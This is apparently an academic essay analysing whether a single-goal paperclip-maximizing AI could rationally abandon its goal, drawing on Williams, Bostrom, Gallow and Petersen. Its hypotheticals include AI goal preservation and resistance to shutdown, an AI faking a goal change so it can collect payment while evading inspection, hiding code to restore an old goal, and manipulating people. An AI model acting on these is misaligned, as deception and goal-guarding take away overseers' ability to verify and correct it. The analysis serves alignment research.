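One might object that a system with a single motive only calculates. If practical reasoning needs a second motive to guide the choice of means, the machine never reasons practically, and Williams's test does not apply to it.

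It seems more natural to treat the machine as a minimal case of deliberation, since it chooses between plans in light of what it wants. But if the objection is right, the machine has no internal reasons of any kind, including reasons to make paperclips, so it still has no reason to stop. The objection also doesn't affect what the machine would do. Bostrom allowed for highly intelligent systems so alien that they contain nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, and thought people might still be able to build such a system to pursue any given goal.

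The stipulation of a single motive also has to cover motives the machine could acquire. Finlay distinguishes a desire that someone has without currently feeling it from a disposition to acquire a desire. On the narrow reading of the motivational set, only the first belongs in it. A machine could then have only one motive in its set and still be disposed to acquire others, for example by reading certain poems. To rule this out, we have to stipulate that no argument, picture or piece of information would give it a new motive through its thinking. We don't have to rule out other causes of change, such as cosmic rays corrupting its memory and leaving it wanting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy glosses Williams's view as covering only what an agent might come to care about without brainwashing or other violence to its capacity to deliberate.

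A more ambitious objection is that no agent can have just one motive, because some motives follow from any motivational set. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two traditions that argue for this. Followers of Aristotle and Aquinas derive the shared motives from human nature, which the machine lacks, while followers of Kant derive them from the nature of agency, which would include the machine. Since Williams counted Kant as an internalist, he could not dismiss the Kantian argument just by pointing out that the machine cares only about paperclips.

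The philosopher Alan Gewirth made a modern argument of this kind. Any agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue its goals, whatever they are. Gewirth held that it must therefore claim a right to them, and that consistency then obliges it to grant the same right to every other agent. The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. The machine needs freedom because its freedom produces paperclips. It can want people not to interfere, and take steps to stop them, without thinking that they have a duty to leave it alone. Since human freedom produces far fewer paperclips, the machine can consistently want freedom for itself and not for us.

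### Could anybody build it?

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis for highly intelligent agents. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Neither exception applies to the paperclip goal.

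In the simplest case, an agent's designers write its utility function, the formula it uses to rank outcomes, separately from the parts that predict and plan, so they can replace the formula without changing the rest. Armstrong's theoretical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it is given and is, in theory, about as good at this as any agent could be. No computer can run AIXI, but computable approximations exist.

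To get from there to a machine that could exist in our universe, Armstrong imagines asking an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, to design a real machine that would achieve the agent's goal. The agent would design the most effective machine that physics allows. Armstrong argues that the designer need not be possible, because the question is only whether the machine could exist.

This thought experiment shows what someone who denies the conclusion has to accept, though it doesn't prove that an effective design exists, since even a perfect designer can't find a design that doesn't exist. If no efficient machine could have the goal of making paperclips, then a human society that devoted a million years and enormous resources to building one would have to fail, and no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and it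 is hard to think of any evidence for them.

He also describes ways people might give strange goals to a machine of human-level ability. They might copy the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Or they might combine two programs, one whose main goal is its own survival and another that threatens to erase the first whenever paperclip production falls. The combined system would pursue paperclip production much as a person obeys a gunman.

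These constructions support Armstrong's thesis better than they support the existence of a single-motive machine. He counts an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that standard the threatened program and its gunman together have the goal of making paperclips. But the program's motives in Williams's sense would include survival, and sound reasoning from a wish to survive might lead it to disable the gunman. The edited charity worker might likewise keep friendships, tastes and a conscience. The case for a machine with one exact goal therefore rests on the argument from replacing the utility function.

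Armstrong adds an argument about superintelligent machines, based on what he calls an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If anyone could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a less intelligent machine whose goal was to maximize paperclips. The machine would use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then take the one that led to the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why an agent with a silly goal couldn't get the same predictions as an agent with good goals.

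Armstrong makes a similar argument against the idea that all superintelligences designed by people would converge on a few goals. For that idea to be true, designers who wanted paperclips and had heard of the convergence would have to fail every time they tried to prevent it. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

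Armstrong claims to have made his thesis more likely, but not to have proved it, for machines that people could build. He points out that neural networks, for example, have no separate utility function to replace. His arguments make it very hard to maintain that the single-motive machine is impossible, but they do not show that anyone is likely to build one.

### Would understanding itself change the machine's goal?

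In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can act without human guidance, even when it has a fixed purpose. Totschnig uses the word as Kant did, for the ability to give oneself the law, and he thinks an AI could be autonomous in this sense too. He claims that such an AI is possible in general, not that anyone can build one today.

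His opponents hold that a rational agent will never change its final goal, because doing so would make the goal harder to achieve. Totschnig replies that they wrongly treat what an agent wants as separate from what it understands. Part of his reply concerns the meaning of a goal, which can shift as the agent learns more, but an exact definition is meant to exclude that. The other part concerns whether the agent accepts the goal as valid, and it applies even to a perfectly defined paperclip:

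1. A general intelligence understands itself and its history as well as the outside world, so it also understands what goals are.
2. A goal has a claim on an agent only because it serves some higher value or principle. Without one, it is irrelevant.
3. A general intelligence will therefore adopt only goals that its own values support.
4. Making as many paperclips as possible is very unlikely to be one of them.

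Totschnig concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximizer, but also that we cannot hope to keep a superintelligence as a loyal servant, since it might reject a goal of serving humanity in the same way.

The argument fails for the single-motive machine at the third step. The machine can accept the second step as a fact about goals and conclude that no higher value supports making paperclips. That conclusion would matter to an agent that wants its goals to have support, or is at least disposed to drop those that lack it, but the machine has no such desire or disposition. It can understand that people sometimes abandon a career when they see no point in it, and use this knowledge to predict and manipulate them, without being inclined to abandon its own goal.

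Totschnig could answer that a readiness to drop unsupported goals is part of understanding what a goal is, not an extra motive. But then we can ask what supports his higher values. If every value needs support from another, the demand for support never ends. If some values need no support, Totschnig has to explain why "the more paperclips the better" could not be one of them. The machine might conclude that all values are arbitrary, but then its present goal is no worse than any other, and it has no reason to replace it.

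The agent Totschnig describes therefore changes its goal because it has a richer motivational set than the paperclip machine. On Finlay's wide reading, its disposition to drop unsupported goals belongs to that set, so a sound deliberative route leads from the set to a new goal. On the narrow reading, the disposition lies outside the set, and the agent has no reason for the change on Williams's account, though the change may still happen. Totschnig may well be right about many AIs that people could build, since a machine that learned about goals from human beings might also pick up their habit of questioning them. A single-motive machine would then be less likely, but still possible.

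In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Dennis agrees with Totschnig that AIs will probably change their goals, but for different reasons. The argument that they never will assumes that a machine can predict perfectly which actions would alter its utility function. No machine can, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. A machine might therefore take an action to make more paperclips and unexpectedly change its own goal. This is a good reason to doubt that a goal will last forever, but it does not give the machine a reason to change its goal, since the change would result from a prediction error.

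Dennis also doubts that an agent needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine whose goal of making paperclips is subordinate to a goal of serving humanity. When the machine judges that the world has enough paperclips, it uses the higher goal to choose something else to make. Many people would call this machine autonomous, although its highest goal never changes. In Williams's terms, the machine made paperclips only as a means, so it stopped through ordinary reasoning about means.

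Dennis describes other designs in which values restrain a goal without replacing it. For example, Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a target if attacking it would break the laws of war. A paperclip machine with such a governor would reject some plans but keep its goal of making paperclips. Dennis points out that if designers could build in values that never changed, they might get a machine that was both fully autonomous and friendly. If the machine works out its values for itself, as Totschnig expects, designers can't be sure it will be friendly.

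### Does Williams's vagueness leave a way out?

Williams set no fixed limit to deliberation, so perhaps nobody can rule out a sound route from valuing paperclips to valuing kindness. Dannenberg, in *An Indeterminate Conception of Practical Reasoning*, defends this vagueness as essential and connects it with the ideals of honesty that, on this reading, also motivate Williams's objection to external reasons.

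We have stipulated the machine's goal exactly, so its motivational set is not vague. But deliberation still includes imagination, which can lead a human being from one motive to a very different one. A collector who loves paperclips might come to see that he loves neat solutions to small problems, and then take up bookbinding. His love of paperclips had many sides, whereas the machine's goal is only to increase a number. It is unclear how far imagination may take an agent from its motives and still count as deliberation, but that does not help the machine reason its way to a new goal, because its only motive gives imagination nothing to develop.

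Lillehammer adds that even a vague account must rule out some changes of mind as unsound, or it would have no content. If the machine suddenly switched from wanting paperclips to wanting human happiness, and nothing in its earlier motive explained the change, we would have no more reason to call this deliberation than if it had switched to wanting staples.

If sound deliberation must include sympathy for everyone it affects, then the machine is deliberating badly, and sound deliberation might well change its goal. Lillehammer's main argument is that deliberating is something an agent does, so if the machine has a reason to deliberate sympathetically whatever it wants, it has an external reason. He thinks any fixed standard of sound deliberation raises the same problem for internalists. They can reply that a standard need not be a reason, just as the rules of addition determine the right total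 without giving anybody a reason to add. But if the standard of sympathy is not a reason, the machine has no reason to meet it, and its only reason to think about its goal at all is that doing so might lead to more paperclips.

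## A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to change its goal

A machine whose only motive is to maximize paperclips cannot use sound reasoning to abandon that goal unless doing so would produce more paperclips. Suppose the machine can edit its own utility function. It can keep its goal or replace it with maximizing staples.

### The argument for keeping the goal

If the machine keeps its goal, it expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips. If it switches, it will finish the 10,000 paperclips already on the production line and then make 1,000,000 staples. It has to choose before the switch, while it still ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, so the staples count for nothing and it keeps its goal.

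Bostrom generalized the argument. Agents are more likely to achieve their present final goals if they still have those goals later, so they have a reason now to prevent changes to them. He thought preserving final goals was in a sense more fundamental than survival. The machine could let somebody scrap its hardware if a copy with the same goal carried on. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will drop whenever it finds a better means.

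As Dennis noted, the argument works only if the machine can predict which actions would alter its utility function. The machine must also judge the whole future by the goal it has now. It then maximizes V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) and so on, where V₀ is its goal at the moment of choice and sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t. A machine that judges each moment by the goal it will have then maximizes V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) and so on, where Vₜ is its goal at time t.

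For a machine of the latter kind, staples count once it wants them. Switching to staples then scores 1,010,000, slightly more than keeping the paperclip goal. The machine would score even higher by adopting a goal that needs no effort, such as wanting atoms to exist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses a similar case, in which an AI tampers with the internal counter that measures its progress. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström conclude that people had mistaken the AI's final goal, which was always a high number on the counter. Likewise, a machine that would swap paperclips for any easier goal never had paperclips as its final goal.

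Even a machine that does want paperclips will give up only a limited number of them to protect its goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and might fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault will turn the paperclip machine into a staple machine. If the fault would mean 990,000 fewer paperclips, the risk means 9,900 fewer on average. The machine would give up 9,000 paperclips for a safeguard that removed the risk, but not 10,000.

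Agents with several goals are harder to predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. Preserving a goal may also fail to serve the whole set. A machine that wanted both paperclips and stamps might do better overall by losing its interest in stamps, if that won it a powerful ally who hated stamps.

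### When giving up the goal makes more paperclips

Now suppose that a staple company offers the machine 2,000,000 paperclips, all of the right alloy, shape and size, if it makes the switch.

| Option | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch without payment | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Switch and receive the payment | 2,010,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pretend to switch and receive the payment | 3,000,000 | 0 |

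The machine should accept, since switching now leads to about twice as many paperclips as keeping the goal. Any payment above 990,000 would be enough. If the machine suspects the company won't pay, it should still accept as long as the chance of payment is above 49.5%.

As the last row shows, the machine would prefer to fake the change, collect the payment and go on making paperclips. If the company catches it and refuses to pay, the machine still makes its own 1,000,000 paperclips, so faking is better whenever its chance of success is above 50.5%. The company needs some way to inspect the machine's goal, or it will probably pay for a change the machine hasn't made.

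Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think three conditions hold in most cases where an AI would want to change its utility function: the AI expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. They expect an AI that was by far the most powerful agent to keep its goal, because it would have little need to please anyone.

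Bostrom listed four factors that can lead agents to change their final goals deliberately:

1. Other agents can see their goals and draw conclusions from them. An agent whose partners doubt its word might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let the partners verify this.
2. Other agents have preferences about what their goals should be. An agent might change its goals to satisfy those preferences or to frustrate them.
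3. They have a final goal about their own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that compassion motivates.
4. Part of the goal costs more to store or process than it is ever likely to be worth, so they delete that part.

The staple company's offer falls under the second factor. The third doesn't apply to the paperclip machine because it has no goals about its own goals, and the fourth hardly applies to a goal as short as "more paperclips".

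Most of the cases that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe illustrate the first factor. In one, an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it nicely. Once she had done so, the AI would gain nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the AI could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, Alice would believe the promise, and both would be better off. The same change would make the AI's threats believable.

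In another case, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, because the other would rather have $20 than nothing. But if both have given themselves this preference, neither gets anything. An AI might similarly give itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, so that nobody tries to blackmail it.

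In the oddest case, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet hostile agents, so it openly changes its goal to include a hatred of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these still count as paperclips under its original goal.

In all these cases, the AI approves the change by the goal it has at the time. A series of such changes can still end in disaster for the goal it started with. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and make it binding by both adopting a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now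 wants paperclips to disappear. It could have prevented this if the shared goal had ruled out any later change that was a loss by its original goal.

In Williams's terms, the paperclip maximizer had a sound deliberative route to joining the alliance, and the ally it became had a sound deliberative route to hating paperclips. This doesn't show that the original machine had any reason to end up hating them, because the second route started from a motive that the original machine lacked.

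Competition could push AIs to change their goals further. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe a crowded environment in which every AI has the same technology and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each day, every AI plays a game with a randomly chosen partner, and the two can rely on each other to cooperate only if their goals visibly commit them to it. If AIs that devote a larger share of their goal to influencing others in this way win more resources, and the AIs cannot agree on a limit, that share approaches 100% and little remains of what any of them originally wanted. The survivors might all have nearly the same goal, because it kept them alive and not because they had found anything wrong with their original goals.

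These are thought experiments, and they rely on AIs being able to show each other what they want. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström admit that an AI could hide a virus near its code to restore the old goal later, and that this possibility would make other agents trust it less. But the cases show that an AI that wants to maximize paperclips could decide to give up that goal.

### The timing problem

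A more radical challenge is that rationality might not require the machine to keep its goal even when nobody pays it to change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Someone who wants consistent values and sorts out her contradictory opinions is being means-rational. If she later decides that consistency doesn't matter in itself and stops pursuing it, she is exercising ends-rationality.

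Ends-rationality could obviously lead an agent to drop a goal. But Bostrom's argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to almost any superintelligence, including one that never asks whether its ends are worth having. It therefore has to rely on means-rationality alone, and Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Applied to the paperclip machine, their argument runs as follows:

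1. Means-rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. It doesn't require them to have any particular goal.
2. Until the switch, the machine wants paperclips and does what is needed to make them.
3. After the switch, it stops making paperclips, but it no longer wants them.
4. So there is no moment at which it fails to take the means to a goal it has at that moment.

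They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AIs will drop their goals. They claim only that an agent that dropped its goal would not be making a mistake about means.

Critics replied that the mistake comes earlier, when the agent decides to drop the goal. One of them adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. If she decides not to press it, she fails to do something necessary for a blue wall while she still wants one.

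Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for people to deprive themselves of means they will need later. Marian would be irrational to throw away her paintbrush, for example, because she would wake up still wanting a blue wall and unable to paint one. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian gives up the goal, she wakes up wanting something else, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

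The critic answers that means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, and an agent can violate it before failing at anything. This seems the better account of Marian's decision. It also doesn't depend on a dispute over when requirements about means apply. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero argues that Sergio Tenenbaum's view, that such requirements come from what people are intentionally doing and not from what they intend, is too narrow. Marian is already painting the wall and intends to finish it, so the requirement applies to her on either view.

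Another objection is that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her, but she drops the goal on Monday night and refuses a slice on Tuesday. If she looks ahead on Monday and counts the times she will refuse cake, she finds none if she keeps the goal and one if she drops it. She would miss this if she looked only one step ahead. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that however far ahead she looks, dropping the goal also leads to no failures, because refusing cake on Tuesday isn't a failure once eating it is no longer her goal.

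The two sides measure success differently. If Ronya wants never to fail at a goal she currently has, dropping the goal works as well as eating the cake. But the paperclip machine's goal is for paperclips to exist, and the switch leaves the world 990,000 short, whether or not anyone will mind by then. We also defined the machine as picking the plan with the most expected paperclips, so making the unpaid switch would break its own rule for choosing. If means-rationality permits the switch, then maximizing expected paperclips demands more than means-rationality does.

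Some critics therefore suspect that the argument is about what a goal is. A worker who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't seem to have that goal. Gandhi didn't want to kill anyone, and presumably would have refused to become someone who did. Southan answers that a goal is any end an agent intends to bring about for its own sake, and that a superintelligence might not care about its goals in the way people do. Someone who believes that murder is wrong may have a reason not to become a murderer, but Bostrom cannot assume that every AI has such beliefs. This is fair, but the paperclip maximizer doesn't need moral beliefs to resemble Gandhi. It only has to care about what happens in the future, including after its goal has changed.

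The most practical reply is that people are likely to build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, whatever rationality requires of agents in general. Human beings are roughly like that, current AIs seem to be somewhat like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. Southan finds this reply plausible. It would give engineers grounds to expect the systems they build to preserve their goals, but it wouldn't show that every possible superintelligence would do so. The timing problem is therefore a serious objection to Bostrom's argument as a claim about all rational agents, but it gives little reason to expect an actual maximizer to abandon its goal.

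### What if we don't know the goal?

We know what the paperclip maximizer wants, but Bostrom's argument is supposed to help even when we don't know an agent's desires. Gallow therefore tests it on Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a score for how well it satisfies her desires. Before learning anything about Sia, we expect the same average score for every outcome, and a score above the average is as likely as one equally far below it. Learning one outcome's score doesn't help us predict the others. Sia knows her own desires and always chooses the option with the highest expected score.

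Gallow then gives her a choice between keeping her desires and changing them. If she keeps them, she will choose between two prizes, a and b. If she changes them, she will certainly choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. Half the time she already prefers a, and the change makes no difference to her. The other half she prefers b, and the change would keep her from getting the prize she wants. So she sometimes has a reason to keep her desires and never has one to change them.

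Sia might also care about whether her desires change, and Gallow allows for this. There are then three outcomes she could bring about:

- keep her desires and get a;
- keep her desires and get b;
- change her desires and get a.

She can pick the better of two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but only one outcome is available if she changes them. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three outcomes' scores come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest score, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. If keeping them let her choose from nine outcomes instead of two, she would keep them nine times out of ten.

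The bias arises because Sia can use her present desires to make later choices if she keeps them. Gallow assumes that she judges the change by those desires, so the result doesn't answer Southan, Ward and Semler's claim about what rationality requires. But it still supports Bostrom by showing that an agent who judges the future by her present desires will often keep them, even if we have no idea what they are.

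The bias also depends on the choice Sia faces, as Gallow shows with a two-button example. Sia wants to press the left button as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left. If she always presses the right button, she keeps her original desire but never acts on it. If she presses the left, she loses that desire until she next presses the right. Over ten rounds, she can press the left button five times if she lets her desires change, but never if she protects her original desire.

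Gallow has no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face, and so can say only that keeping desires is more likely than changing them in a great many cases. Gallow still finds desire preservation the most plausible of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, and finds no comparable bias towards survival, better technology or more resources. An AI biased towards keeping its desires might resist being shut down by people who wanted to change them, but Gallow doesn't think this makes catastrophe the default outcome. Gallow also grants Bostrom, for the sake of argument, the assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random. Training an AI for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

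### What the machine has reason to do

On Williams's account, an agent may have a reason to protect a goal, may have no reason to abandon it, and may be rationally permitted to let it lapse. Which of these are true of the paperclip machine depends on its situation. The debate about goal preservation can obscure these possibilities by making it sound as though a machine either must keep its goal or has a reason to give it up.

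| Situation | Reason to protect the goal? | Reason to give it up? | Permitted to let it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching costs 990,000 paperclips | Yes | No | Southan, Ward and Semler say yes, their critics say no |
| The company pays 2,000,000 for the switch | Yes, but a weaker one | Yes | Yes |
| No steel is left and nobody is paying | No | No | Yes |

Ordinarily, the machine has an internal reason to protect its desire for paperclips, because it can reach that conclusion by sound deliberation from the desire itself. The company's payment gives it a stronger reason to change its goal, but the first reason remains because the machine would still lose its own future production. Once the steel runs out for good, the number of paperclips will be the same whatever the machine wants, so it no longer has a reason to protect its goal, though this doesn't give it a reason to change.

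If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the machine is permitted to let its goal lapse in the ordinary case too, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so. A permission doesn't favour one new goal over another, and anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will become moral by thinking needs it to have a reason that leads it towards morality.

An agent can also coherently do something it has no reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that a certain button will do it. His intention to press it is, in a sense, coherent. Theories that base reasons on desires imply that he ought to press it, while theories that base them on value presumably do not. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, argues that having a goal neither is nor provides a reason, though having worthwhile ends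 can affect the reasons people have. On that view, the machine's desire for paperclips gives it no reason to protect that desire, even in the first row of the table. Williams would disagree, but on either view we should expect the machine to protect its goal whenever that leads to more paperclips.

For the same reason, switching goals in return for paperclips isn't an example of a machine reasoning its way out of a mistaken goal. Unlike the man with the petrol, the machine has learned nothing that counts against what it wants. It accepts the offer because it still wants paperclips, and it would refuse if the company offered two billion staples instead.

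Some people change their final goals in a way that looks more like correction. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one because they expect to come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that they may already want to become the kind of person who cares about somebody else that way. An AI with a similar wish could have a reason to become kinder even if it was offered nothing in return. The paperclip maximizer has no such wish, so its new goal would depend on who offered it enough paperclips, and the same offer would work for a charity that wanted it to be kind or a criminal gang that wanted its help.

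## An AI whose goal is vague or rests on a false belief

So far, the paperclip machine's goal has specified exactly what counts as a paperclip. Most instructions are less precise, and some rest on false beliefs. Designers might tell an AI to make paperclips without defining them, to make them from a substance that doesn't exist, or to do whatever is right. In each case, sound reasoning can change what the AI pursues, though not always in the way people hope.

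### Which objects count as paperclips?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples or C-clamps count, and whether something is still a paperclip if it is 20 nanometres long, would snap at the first use, or exists only in a computer simulation. The most important question for people is whether an object still counts when nobody will be left to use it. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the machine has to spare some paper and some people, though it might keep the people only to clip the paper.

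Designers could settle some of these questions in advance, but not all. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more like it doesn't help much, because the machine would have to know whether "like it" refers to the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

Thinking harder about means won't answer these questions either. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without stops or changes. A commuter stuck in traffic might say that somebody should build it at once, but suppliers couldn't be asked to bid on a part until somebody had decided what "it" was. Deciding that is called specification, and papers by Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins helped draw attention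 to it.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found the idea in Aristotle, who said that people deliberate about what is "toward the end". Something can be toward an end by causing it, as a cloak causes warmth, or by being part of it, as dinner with friends is part of an entertaining evening. According to Wiggins, Aristotle saw working out what the end is as an intellectual problem, and solving it as part of practical wisdom.

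Williams called answers to problems of this kind "constitutive solutions". In *Internal and external reasons*, he credited Kolnai with the point that merely discovering a cause is not practical reasoning, and he also referred readers to Wiggins. An internalist can therefore accept that people reason about their ends. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) accepts a general form of internalism and distinguishes specification from both deduction and reasoning about means. For example, deduction from "Make paperclips" can't settle whether staples count, because the goal doesn't logically imply either answer.

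If the definite end doesn't follow from the vague one, people need some other way to avoid choosing it arbitrarily. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which draws on Aristotle and Kant, notes that a person's other ends affect how best to specify a given end. Someone planning an entertaining evening may also want to rest, save money and see an old friend, and these wishes narrow the choice. A machine that has only a vague wish for paperclips has no other ends to narrow its choice.

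### Can an AI learn its final goal?

Petersen argues that if designers can't write out a complex goal, the AI will have to learn it. Learning an instrumental goal is easy enough. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen as a means to winning. It won more games when it kept the queen, but it will still sacrifice the queen to win.

A final goal seems to have no such standard behind it. Petersen calls the resulting problem Hume's dilemma:

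1. If an AI changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and meeting that standard was its real final goal all along.
2. If it changes its final goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary, and the AI has not learned anything.

Either way, it hasn't learned a final goal, yet people seem to learn final goals all the time. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops caring about hoarding money and starts caring about good cheer, and most readers think he has changed for the better. One could say that he merely found a better means to the happiness he always wanted, though this leaves out most of what he learned. As Aristotle complained, calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until somebody says what happiness is. Petersen concludes that no sharp line separates working out one's final ends from finding means to a vaguer end.

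He answers the dilemma by using coherence as the standard, which he thinks has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. An agent that reasons this way tries to make its beliefs and desires fit together, and is willing to revise any of them. If its draft definition both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres long, it has to change the definition. Goals influence beliefs too. An AI that suspects that stronger, lighter wire would help it make more paperclips has a reason to study materials science.

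Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, concedes that one could call maximal coherence the true, fixed and unlearnable goal of such an agent, which comes close to accepting the first half of the dilemma. He adds that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because it needs some existing wants to make coherent. For the paperclip machine, coherence rules out contradictory definitions of a paperclip, but "anything clip-shaped counts" and "only usable clips count" are both coherent.

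We can apply Williams's account without deciding whether this is really learning a final goal. An agent can deliberate soundly from a vague motive to a more definite one, which it then has an internal reason to pursue. The change may matter a great deal to the people nearby, but specification alone can only take an agent to something its vague goal could already have meant, so the machine could get from "paperclips" to "usable paperclips" but not to "human happiness".

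### Acting before the definition is settled

An AI doesn't have to settle on a definition before it acts. Bostrom favoured a design, adapted from the work of Daniel Dewey, that considers many possible utility functions and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. It then ranks outcomes by the weighted average

U(w) = p₁U₁(w) + p₂U₂(w) + …

where w is an outcome and pᵢ is the probability that Uᵢ is right. The designers supply a criterion of rightness. In Bostrom's example, the right values are the ones he has described in a sealed envelope. The AI doesn't know what he wrote, but it can guess that hurting people would probably go against it. Bostrom acknowledged that the final goal of such an AI never changes. It learns only what the goal is.

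Suppose the envelope contains a definition of "paperclip". Any clip-shaped object counts under the loose definition, but only one that somebody can use to hold paper counts under the strict definition. Plan A makes 1,000 clip-shaped objects that nobody can use, and plan B makes 700 usable paperclips. Let p be the probability that the loose definition is right.

| Plan | Score if the loose definition is right | Score if the strict definition is right | Expected score |
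|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000p |
| B | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The machine chooses plan A only if 1,000p is greater than 700, so p must be above 0.7. If p is 0.6, it chooses plan B even though it thinks the loose definition is more likely to be right, because the usable paperclips count under either definition.

The machine also has a reason to open the envelope. If it looks first, it has a 60% chance of learning that plan A will score 1,000 and a 40% chance of learning that it should choose plan B and score 700. Its average score is then 880, compared with 700 if it chooses without looking, so it would give up as many as 180 paperclips to look. A machine with an exact goal has no comparable reason to consult anyone about what it should want. But the reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. When p is 0.99, looking is worth only 7 paperclips.

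The threshold of 0.7 holds only if one paperclip counts for the same amount on both definitions. If a usable paperclip scored two points on the strict definition, plan B would score 1,400 on that definition, and plan A would win only if p exceeded about 0.82. Neither definition fixes this exchange rate, so the designers have to choose one.

Petersen also warns of "thinkful wishing", in which people change what they want to match the world, whereas in wishful thinking they come to believe that the world is how they want it to be. An example is someone who decides that the grapes out of reach were probably sour. The paperclip machine might look only for evidence that favours the loose definition, because then it could expect a score of 1,000. Petersen reports that Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter found an incentive of this kind in one standard design for learning values. Such a one-sided search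 is a mistake for a machine that cares about what is written in the envelope, since becoming more confident doesn't change the writing. If the envelope contains the strict definition, the machine's preference for plan A depends on a false belief and, by Williams's rule, gives it no reason to carry out the plan.

The envelope may not settle whether unusable paperclips count, because the designers never thought about them. In that case, p isn't the probability of anything, and the machine has to choose a definition instead of discovering one. It could still ask what the designers wanted paperclips for, and Petersen thinks this question could lead it to ethics.

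### From learned goals to ethics

His argument runs as follows:

1. Designers can't program a complex final goal directly, so a superintelligence must learn it, and the best way to learn it is to seek coherence.
2. A coherent agent's goals have to fit together over time. Petersen supports this with the case of a woman who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and has to plot against her Tuesday self.
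3. Software can copy itself, merge with other software and swap memories. There is therefore no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goals. Bostrom called a series of agents united by their goals a "teleological thread".
4. The thread also runs backwards. The designers aimed the AI at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own. To learn its goal, it should study theirs, and it will find that they wanted paperclips they could use.
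5. The designer may be a mad scientist who wants to turn her old boss into paperclips. But other people shaped her goals too, and no sharp line separates her goals from theirs. The AI therefore has to consider everybody's goals.
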